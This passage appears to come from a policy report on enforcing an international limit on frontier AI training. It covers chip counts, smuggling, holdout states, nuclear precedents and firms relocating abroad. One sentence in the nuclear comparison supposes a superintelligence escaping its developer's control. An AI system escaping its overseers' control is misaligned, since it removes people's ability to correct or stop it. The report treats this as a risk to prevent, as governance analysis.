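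The main obstacle is equipment. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) notes that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have all tightened exports of advanced chipmaking technology, and that ASML withholds its high-end lithography machines. All three would probably sign an agreement, so they could keep these limits if China stayed outside it.

If a B300 equals about 2.5 H100s in computing power, Huawei's output would add between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents a year to a Chinese stock of about 2 million. Epoch AI's ceiling of 4 percent would allow perhaps 700,000. China could maintain a large fleet of AI chips by itself, but at this rate it could not build one comparable to the American fleet.

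This assumes that sales from abroad stop. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so this stockpile alone would raise the Chinese total by 30 percent. In November the obstacle was Beijing, which had not approved large-scale imports. If China declined to join an agreement, it could approve them in a day.

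China could also retaliate. It supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use and has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed for semiconductors, according to Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption of chip supplies as the United States, so a complete break in supplies would hurt China more. Signatories that were limiting AI training anyway could manage with fewer AI chips, but a shortage would also affect cars, phones and other products that contain semiconductors.

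### Smuggled chips and missing records

The record of American export controls suggests that governments keep track of chips poorly today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

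Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. One was to add up the chips reported in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjust for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The other was to multiply the likely number of sellers in China by the likely volume each one handles, which gave a median of about 700,000. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000. The greatest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that gets detected, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

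Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged smuggling. In one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet tested many of these allegations. If most smuggling is on this scale, regular visits to large buyers would catch much of it. But small deals are harder to detect, so large deals probably make up a smaller share of all smuggling than of the known cases.

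Trade statistics show similar gaps. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records shipping there. Much of the Taiwan gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. But the servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI hardware.

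Nanos and colleagues conclude that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At OpenAI's ratio of computing power to electricity, that is about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range. Their estimate includes chips that arrived in 2026. They sell the underlying data, so outsiders can check only part of the estimate.

Chips go missing because the designer seldom sells directly to the user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University explains that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom can divert it. He and his colleagues compared five ways of checking where a chip is and judged two to be good enough: physically inspecting it, and timing a signal between the chip and trusted servers. Timing the signal was the more cost-effective of the two in their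 simulations. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, but the missing signal would at least give inspectors a place to start looking.

### Could inspectors find 98.5 percent?

Plan A requires much better tracking than this. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, says the two governments could track 98.5 percent of chips. The untracked 1.5 percent would be 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, but 750,000 of a stock of 50 million, so the same percentage becomes less reassuring as the stock grows.

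The smuggling record is an imperfect guide to whether inspectors could realistically account for 98.5 percent of the chip stock. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the authorities there have had little reason to look for them. Under Plan A, Beijing would be one of the inspectors and could require every reseller to hand over its sales records. Concentrated ownership also helps, because nearly all the uncertainty lies in the roughly one quarter of the stock held outside the largest companies. To reach 98.5 percent overall, inspectors could miss only about 6 percent of that quarter. This seems possible with two willing governments, but nobody will know until they attempt a full count.

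### Phones, laptops and graphics cards

These totals exclude consumer hardware. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* points out that some gaming graphics cards can handle demanding AI work and are largely exempt from export controls. A register of AI chips would miss them too.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the danger is small for now. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Slow connections and small memories make each device far less useful than its raw speed suggests. He can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many machines, but not in secret.

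Plan A proposes that governments act once consumer hardware production doubles, either by capping sales or by having manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI. At current growth rates, production would double in the mid-2030s, but a boom driven by AI could make that happen sooner.

Alexander's argument is stronger for a secret project than for a holdout state, which has no need to hide. An average over phones and laptops also understates the computing power of the best gaming cards, which a buyer can stack in a warehouse and link with fast connections. That warehouse would still be a data centre, though an inefficient one, with a power supply and a record of large orders. An inspectorate could reasonably watch for bulk purchases and leave individual owners alone.

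### How long an outsider's chips would last

If signatories cut off new supplies, an outsider's stock will shrink as chips fail. The Institute for Progress finds that earlier generations of AI chips were used for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which began with the H100 in 2022.

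Four years is probably too short a chip lifetime to assume for an outsider under embargo. Companies retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but an outsider that can't buy newer ones would run the old ones until they break. If 10 percent failed each year, a fleet of 2 million would shrink to about 1.5 million after three years and 1 million after six and a half. Huawei's present output would replace most of the chips China lost, and might exceed the losses.

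Better algorithms would also make up for the losses. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves each year, the 1.5 million chips left after three years could do what 12 million can do today. Wear would seriously constrain an outsider only if algorithmic progress slowed sharply or the outsider lacked the scale to benefit from it.

The table shows how many H100-equivalents each agreement would have left uncovered at the end of 2025. The ranges assume that the countries joining the first two agreements hold between a third and two-thirds of the 3.6 million chips outside the United States and China, and that the holdouts from a broad treaty hold between 5 and 25 percent of them. "Measured" means that Epoch AI estimated the number from sales or customs records. The totals for 2026 will be higher, but they may not grow in proportion to the world's stock, because most new chips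 have gone to the United States.

| Uncovered chips | US, China and close allies | US and allies, without China | Broad treaty, few holdouts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In China | 0 | 2.0 million | 0 | Measured, uncertain |
| In other non-members | 1.8 million | 1.8 million | 0.36 million | Assumed share of a measured 3.6 million |
| Hidden inside member states | 0.27 million | 0.24 million | 0.29 million | Assumed, from Plan A's 1.5 percent |
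| Total | 2.1 million | 4.0 million | 0.65 million | Mixed |
| Range of the total | 1.5–2.7 million | 3.5–4.6 million | 0.5–1.2 million | Assumed |
| Share of the world's 20 million | 10% | 20% | 3% | Mixed |
| 100-day runs of 10²⁷ FLOP possible at once, if outsiders pooled everything | 7 | 14 | 2 | Calculated from the total |
| Consumer hardware | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | No reliable conversion |

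## Assess states that refuse to join

The danger from a holdout state depends mainly on what it already has. China has about 2 million H100-equivalents, its own chip industry, and AI models not far behind the best. France has excellent researchers and plenty of electricity, but it buys its AI chips from American companies. North Korea lacks nearly everything a large training run needs. Signatories would have to plan for three kinds of holdout: leading powers, middle powers with money or talent, and sanctioned states that can't get chips.

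### A leading power outside

If the United States or China stays out, the agreement restrains only one side of a race. Without the United States it would hardly be worth signing, because American developers are already ahead and most of the world's AI chips are in the country. The other members could threaten to cut off the Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory that American chip designers need, but the threat would not be very credible because Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence.

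An agreement without China would achieve more the further China is behind in AI. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese models lag depend on the tests used. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek itself had published, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI's set included private tests, on which the model did much worse. On one of these, which involves rewriting a program in a different programming language, it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI's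 *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about level with an American one from the previous December.

Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the gap. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. In 41 attempts to write an exploit, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

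The most recent figures show the same split. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a public American model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks at cyber tasks alone and finds a gap about twice as long for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in that field.

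No test measures the lag in automated research directly. CAISI's private software test is probably the closest substitute, and its results support the longer estimates. About half a year is a reasonable central figure, with three months as the bad case. The gap may now be widening. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months as the United States tightens its controls on chips and on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. All of these figures compare released models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case China's lag behind the real frontier is longer than these estimates.

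If American developers stopped tomorrow, their Chinese competitors would probably reach the same point in about six months, as Scher and colleagues also estimate. Further progress would be slower, because Chinese developers have mostly used methods that others had already tested and would then have to find their own. They would also run short of chips. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times larger than the example used so far, needs 2.9 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. China would have to use every AI chip it has for nearly five months to complete one. The United States has enough chips for about five such runs at once.

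China has plenty of data-centre buildings and electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026 and that China already has more than 24. That is over 40 percent of the American figure, but China has only about 14 percent as much AI computing power. The comparison is loose, because many data centres do ordinary cloud work and published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Still, it suggests that extra chips would help China far more than extra buildings. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's growing electricity supply could help it narrow the gap. China would still need chips to use that electricity. Huawei's site at Horinger has up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment, and Cottier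 and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, expect it to stay far behind the largest American site until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei's chips will improve a good deal by 2030 but are unlikely to catch up with Nvidia's while export controls last.

Money handicaps China less than private investment figures suggest. Private investment in AI came to $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), but these figures leave out most of what the Chinese state spends. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that China's semiconductor fund alone is putting close to $100 billion into the chip industry. Egan also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang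 Wenfeng, who said that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. China also has plenty of researchers, who publish more on AI than those of any other country.

China's motive is harder to judge. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to hospitals, rather than aim for artificial general intelligence. If so, China would give up less by accepting a ceiling than its rivals think. But Chan also said that the Chinese military has long wanted AI for offence as well as defence. China's government may also become more ambitious if it sees its main competitor stop.

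An agreement that left China out would also be fragile. Treaty law lets a state withdraw after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests that a likely trigger would be an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. With China outside, that trigger would exist from the first day, so signatories could hardly call it unforeseen.

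### Middle powers with money, electricity or researchers

The Gulf states have capital and energy, and their governments can approve building sites quickly. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a plan to let the country import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Saudi Arabia signed deals worth more than $80 billion at the same time. If each of the Emirates' chips were only as fast as an H100, seven months of deliveries would be enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 100 days, using about 8 percent of the campus's power. Egan supports these partnerships, but she wants safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in computing power.

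Those chips come with American conditions, and Washington could stop issuing export licences if the Emirates refused to join, but chips already delivered would still work. A Gulf holdout is therefore a much greater worry in 2028, after several years of deliveries, than at the start. A holdout would also need researchers. The Gulf has hired many from abroad, but most of them could leave, and their own governments could tell them to.

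Other middle powers have more talent and less spare electricity. Britain is home to much of Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI's database credits the Gemini models to both Britain and the United States, but the company's owner and most of its hardware are American. Japan and South Korea make equipment and memory that every AI chip depends on, which gives them something to bargain with. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 of its newer chips, enough for two training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once. India has very many engineers, but its national AI programme had only about 38,000 processors in 2025. France has surplus nuclear power and Mistral, the best-known AI company in Europe.

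In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues make the most detailed case for what such countries could do together. They call these countries bridge powers and argue that none of them could keep up with the frontier alone without something like a wartime economy, but that they could build competitive models by pooling chips, researchers and data. They reason that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, while training it costs the same however many countries share the result.

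The blueprint lists 1,079,000 H100-equivalents of computing power for the United States, 231,000 for China, and only 79,000 for the other members of the G7. These figures come from a database of known clusters and add up to about 1.4 million, a small part of the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025, so they are more useful as ratios. The rest of the G7 has about 7 percent of the American level, but even that many chips could complete the 10²⁷ FLOP run in a year. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which together could complete it in about two months. According to the blueprint's notes, all of this assumes continued access to American chips.

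The blueprint's evidence on talent is weaker than it sounds. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 work in or come from a country other than the United States and China. A French scientist who has spent twenty years in California would count towards the 87. The blueprint aims to bring such people home with good salaries and a worthwhile mission, but some would stay where they are. Citations are also a poor measure of who can keep a training run going on 100,000 chips.

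The blueprint projects that the cost of the leading cluster's hardware will rise from $3 billion in 2025 to about $21 billion in 2028. That projection is already out of date, since the New Carlisle site cost $35 billion, including buildings. European commitments of about €20 billion would not keep pace with such spending.

Under a restraint agreement, though, the bridge powers would not have to keep pace, because the frontier would stand still or move at a speed the signatories chose. A coalition that could never win a race might well reach a fixed target. The strongest objection in the blueprint to its own plan is that the leaders keep pulling away, and that would no longer apply once the leaders stopped. A ceiling that looks safe because only two countries can reach it today may be within reach of a dozen a few years later.

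Pooling would take time. The blueprint cites CERN, Airbus and ITER as models, and ITER's members, who signed their agreement to build a fusion reactor in 2006, now expect to begin research operations in 2034. States that pooled their efforts on AI would have to agree on where the chips go, who may use the model and who owns the methods. The blueprint recommends letting appointed managers work without constant votes. This might save years, but governments that want the project for the sake of sovereignty would have to give up control of it.

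The models these countries have trained so far fall well short of what the countries could in theory build. In Epoch AI's index, Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored 146.8. Mistral's model was about level with an Anthropic model from the previous October, and DeepSeek had released a better one in January. The comparison is a year and a half old, but it shows the best-known European company behind both China and the United States. Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B, from 2023, used less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and ran on Amazon's cloud. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. A small country can evidently train a model without a technology giant, but matching the leaders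 is much harder.

These governments may be able to do more, if they tried, than their past models suggest. None of them has yet spent as much on a single model as the leading American companies do, partly because they could buy access to better ones. The blueprint says that countries without frontier AI must either depend on foreign systems, which the supplier can degrade or cut off, or go without and fall behind. They would therefore have a reason to refuse an agreement that froze the American and Chinese lead and offered nothing in return, but guaranteed access to good models would address much of their complaint.

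Most bridge powers would probably still sign, because they depend on the United States for chips and many also depend on it for defence. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of caution, co-wrote the blueprint, which proposes a project meant to compete on safety. The blueprint is better evidence of what middle powers could build than of any wish to defy an agreement. The most likely holdout among them is a single rich state that already has a large stock of chips and believes both superpowers need its friendship.

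### States under sanctions

Russia, Iran and North Korea can't legally buy advanced AI chips from American companies, and none of them can make their own. China is the obvious alternative supplier, but Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Smuggling is the remaining option, but to obtain 290,000 H100-equivalents, a sanctioned state would have to bring in almost half as many as smugglers are thought to have taken into China, a far larger and richer market.

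Russia has the best chance of the three. It has plenty of gas and electricity, a strong tradition in mathematics, and companies such as Sber and Yandex that train their own language models. But the war in Ukraine has strained its budget, and many of its programmers left in 2022. If it had 10,000 H100s, they could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, an eighth of the example run. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, a one-year run on the same chips would be enough three years from now. Sanctions would then have delayed Russia considerably without making that capability impossible to reach.

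Iran has capable engineers, but many emigrate, and it suffered repeated blackouts in 2024 and 2025. North Korea generates roughly 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of just under 3 gigawatts, so a 400-megawatt cluster would take about a seventh of the national supply. Money might be less of an obstacle than one would expect. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. That is most of the price of renting chips for a 10²⁷ FLOP run, though no legitimate company could rent them to North Korea.

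These governments have the strongest motives for refusing to join, because each sees the United States as a threat to its survival. They also have the least to lose, because each is already under sanctions and the threat of more would do little to deter them. For some years, they could do more harm by copying or stealing a finished model than by training their own.

### When buildings set the pace and when chips do

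A state that has obtained the chips still needs a data centre to run them in. Finke, using Epoch AI's records, puts the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre at about 4 months and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt site at 12 months. The 4-month figure matches xAI's first Colossus cluster, which the company built in a disused factory in Memphis. The largest sites take longer to build from empty land, though still under two years according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Everlyn and colleagues put the build time for a 100-megawatt site in China at 12 months. A 10²⁷ FLOP run in 100 days needs about 400 megawatts, so a state would have to build several such sites at once and link them, or build a single larger one.

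A state might suddenly obtain chips, through a deal with a supplier or by seizing a shipment, and have nowhere to put them. How soon it could start training would then depend on how fast it could build. Finke considers a state that was well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit, and is just starting to build. Members would need to be free to respond before it finished, so Finke recommends 4 months' notice for leaving the agreement. The MIRI draft's 12 months would be too long, because an outsider that built in 4 months and trained for 100 days would finish in about seven and a half months.

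In most other cases, a holdout's speed depends on how fast it can get chips. Concrete, electrical transformers and cooling equipment are much easier to buy than AI processors, so a holdout that plans ahead would put up the building first. China is already in roughly this position, with spare power and buildings. Once the building is ready and the chips have arrived, installing and connecting the hardware may take only weeks.

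Construction still gives signatories some warning. Epoch AI tracks American sites through permits, company statements and satellite images, and low-resolution images are available about every three days when the sky is clear. Epoch assumes that a site takes 150 days to go from a finished roof to first operation, unless there is evidence of a longer delay. A holdout would not publish permits, and one that reused an old factory would give less warning. Even so, a new 400-megawatt site with its own substation would be hard to miss. Signatories could have much of a year's notice of a new site, but they might get almost none if chips were shipped to an existing building.

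### The nuclear record

The closest precedent for holdouts is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Members other than the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb less than four years later. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate. Iran pursued its nuclear programme while a member. Governments made many of their nuclear decisions in stages and in secret, so the starting dates in the table are approximate.

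| State | Key project began | First weapon or test | Outside help | Effect of outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1957 | Usable devices by about 1967 | French reactor and plutonium plant, Norwegian heavy water | American visits to the site did not stop the work |
| India | Mid-1950s | Test in 1974 | Canadian reactor, American heavy water | Suppliers restricted nuclear trade after the test; India tested again in 1998 |
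| Pakistan | 1972 | Usable device by the mid-1980s, tests in 1998 | Centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands, Chinese weapon design | The United States cut aid in 1979 and 1990, but the programme continued |
| North Korea | About 1980 | Test in 2006 | Soviet training and research reactor, Pakistani centrifuge technology | A 1994 deal froze plutonium production for eight years |
| Iran | Mid-1980s | None by 2025 | Centrifuge technology from a Pakistani smuggling network | Sabotage, a 2015 deal and bombing in 2025 all caused delays |

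The four that succeeded took between ten and about twenty-six years, and each had help with the part it found hardest. Israel was the fastest and had the most generous partner. The hardest part of an AI project would be getting the chips, so one friendly supplier could matter more than anything the holdout did itself.

Sanctions rarely ended a nuclear programme once a government had decided that its survival depended on the bomb. Sabotage caused limited delays. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them. Negotiated limits worked better while they lasted. The 2015 deal with Iran lengthened the time the country would have needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. After the United States left the deal in 2018, that time shrank to weeks.

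The United States also put other interests ahead of enforcement. During the 1980s it kept sending aid to Pakistan because it needed the country's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Similar interests could weaken enforcement of an AI restraint agreement against a Gulf state that hosts American bases and buys American chips.

A list of holdouts leaves out the countries that gave up their weapons efforts. South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on American protection, started nuclear weapons programmes and dropped them under American pressure. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Pressure worked best on middle powers that risked losing an ally. This is encouraging, because most of the capable AI holdouts would be such countries.

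But AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, and most of them make AI harder to contain. Every bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, so a state that steals a design still has years of work ahead. A trained model is a file, and whoever copies it can skip the training. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has also stayed much the same, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls every year. A nuclear programme takes long enough for sanctions to hurt and for governments to change their minds, whereas a holdout that already had chips might need about a year to build dangerous AI.

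The greatest difference between nuclear and AI agreements is how much failure the world can tolerate. Nine nuclear states are dangerous, but they have so far deterred one another, and a treaty that kept the number at nine instead of twenty-five did a great deal of good. If a single superintelligence could escape its developer's control, a treaty that limited the world to one developer would not be enough. Deterrence would not work either, because the developer would not have chosen the outcome.

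The danger of superintelligence also weakens the case for refusing to join. North Korea's leaders had good reason to think a bomb would make them safer, but a government that believed the warnings about superintelligence would expect to be among its victims and would have little reason to build it. The harder case is a government that doubts the warnings and sees that its strongest rivals have stopped.

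## Assess firms that move to permissive jurisdictions

A government that doubts the warnings about superintelligence may lack the researchers and methods to build a frontier model itself. An AI company that moves there to escape a signatory's limits could bring both. The company would still need chips, electricity and a government willing to tolerate it, and the chips would be the hardest to get.

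### What a firm can take with it

The finished model is the easiest thing for a firm to move. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). At one byte per parameter, it would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Methods can also spread across borders without any staff relocating. Egan points out that DeepSeek released its R1 model just over four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. Many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either through distillation or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

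Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so MIRI argues that even a handful of departures could give another country's programme a disproportionate boost. This is plausible for a Gulf state that has chips but little experience, but less plausible for a country with few chips, because someone who used to run experiments on 100,000 processors can't do the same work on 500. Many researchers would also refuse to move their families abroad, especially if their own government might arrest them for the work.

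An AI company can move its cash abroad quickly unless a court freezes it. But most of its wealth is in its shares, which would lose much of their value if the company gave up its customers and investors at home.

If a firm moved, most of its chips would stay behind. Many AI developers rent their chips from big cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which would not relocate with a customer. A laboratory that owned its hardware would have to ship it abroad. The 290,000 H100s in the example run would fill about 36,000 servers, each weighing roughly 130 kilograms, and customs officers could stop them at the port.

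### Four forms of relocation

A laboratory can move its headquarters and staff to another country. The company behind Manus, an AI agent, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. It built its product on other companies' models, so it had no training cluster to leave behind. China's commerce ministry still opened a review when Meta agreed to buy the company that December. A frontier laboratory has thousands of employees and many investors, so its government would probably hear about a move long before it happened.

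A company can also keep its headquarters at home and set up a subsidiary abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used a subsidiary in Singapore to gain access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips at the British company Nscale's data centre in Norway (Morales 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). The deal was connected to five countries, including the United States, where Nvidia designed the chips, and any of them might have assumed that another was watching it. But the parent company's home government can still hold it responsible for what the subsidiary does.

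Employees can also resign and found a new company abroad, which would have no parent company in the country they left. Moonshot gives some idea of how fast such a company can grow. Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded it in early 2023. Three and a half years later it released Kimi K3, and a funding round was about to value it at more than $30 billion. But Yang was building in China, which has a large AI industry, while American competitors were still advancing the frontier. A team that left after an agreement took effect would have less to copy and far more trouble getting hardware.

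The last form is for the firm to stay in its home country and rent computing power in another. This is the quickest form, because only data and instructions cross the border and work can start soon after the firm signs a contract. But the firm's managers and staff are still subject to the law at home, so it is a poor way to escape a restraint agreement. It suits firms whose government does not object.

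Chinese laboratories have mostly been in that position, since their own government does not cap how much they may train. Their experience is good evidence of how far a chip supplier can control foreign hosts, but it is little help in estimating how many firms would move to escape limits at home.

### Chinese laboratories and their foreign hosts

The US government says Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Buying through a foreign subsidiary was already legally risky. In January 2026 BIS, the US bureau that runs export controls, relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China but kept a presumption against approving sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need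 a licence whenever the buyer's ultimate parent is in China. Quartz (2026) links that reminder to the question of whether Chinese firms had obtained Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

In early November Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres, from which American law still allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that the company mainly wanted to run models but also asked about clusters for training.

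The United States closed this gap on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the new rule would keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide, and also when a data centre changes customers after the chips have arrived.

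"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure in American export law that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work as one system count together. ByteDance's chips in Norway would total about six times the threshold. In 100 days, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than 0.3 percent of the example run but more than twice the level at which the MIRI draft prohibits training. Signatories could copy the American threshold to prevent frontier runs on rented chips, but they would need a much lower one to enforce the MIRI ceiling.

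Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", a threat that works only if the host still wants more American chips.

The rule had an effect almost at once. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, $150 million would have rented about 2,200 of them for a year. By late November the price had fallen 7 percent, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

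Unnamed people familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. If release speed depended only on computing power, this would mean that at least half of the computing power Moonshot uses is abroad. The true share could be lower, because a company short of chips has to cut experiments as well as training. The sources gave this estimate within days of the rule, and it is still untested.

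Among other Chinese companies, Tencent says its next model will be late and Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, but one source blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. The chip rule could delay the model further, into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released a smaller model, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

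Losing foreign hosts would thus slow Moonshot considerably but not stop it. A six-month delay is about as long as China's estimated lag behind the United States, but Moonshot can still use chips inside China, some of them smuggled. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to documents obtained by Bloomberg, the company rented 32 servers with banned B300 chips there. Moonshot disputes this. With eight chips each, those servers would equal only about 640 H100s. A laboratory that had left its own country would have no chips at home to use, so losing its host could end its training altogether.

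American control over hosts also has sources other than law. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia was already imposing a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on cloud partners before the rule took effect. Nanos and colleagues observe that suppliers and investors have begun to hold back from anything connected with China.

The rule's main weakness as a model for a restraint agreement is that it depends on ownership. It covers a subsidiary whose parent is in China, but it would not cover a company that former Moonshot employees founded in Brazil with Brazilian money, even if they trained the same model there.

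### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

Bitcoin miners use computers to compete to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record, and the winner receives new coins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China had almost half of the world's bitcoin-mining power in the spring of 2021. In May the central government announced a crackdown, and the provinces began closing mines. Global mining power fell by about half within two months but had fully recovered by December.

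Much of the equipment went abroad, and new machines that might have been installed in China went elsewhere. Between April and August the American share of mining rose from about 17 to 35 percent, and Kazakhstan's from 8 to 18 percent. China's recorded share fell to zero in July, then jumped back to more than 20 percent in September. The Cambridge researchers suspected that many miners had never stopped and had used the summer to disguise their location. In January 2022 China was still the second-largest mining country, with perhaps half as much mining power as before the ban.

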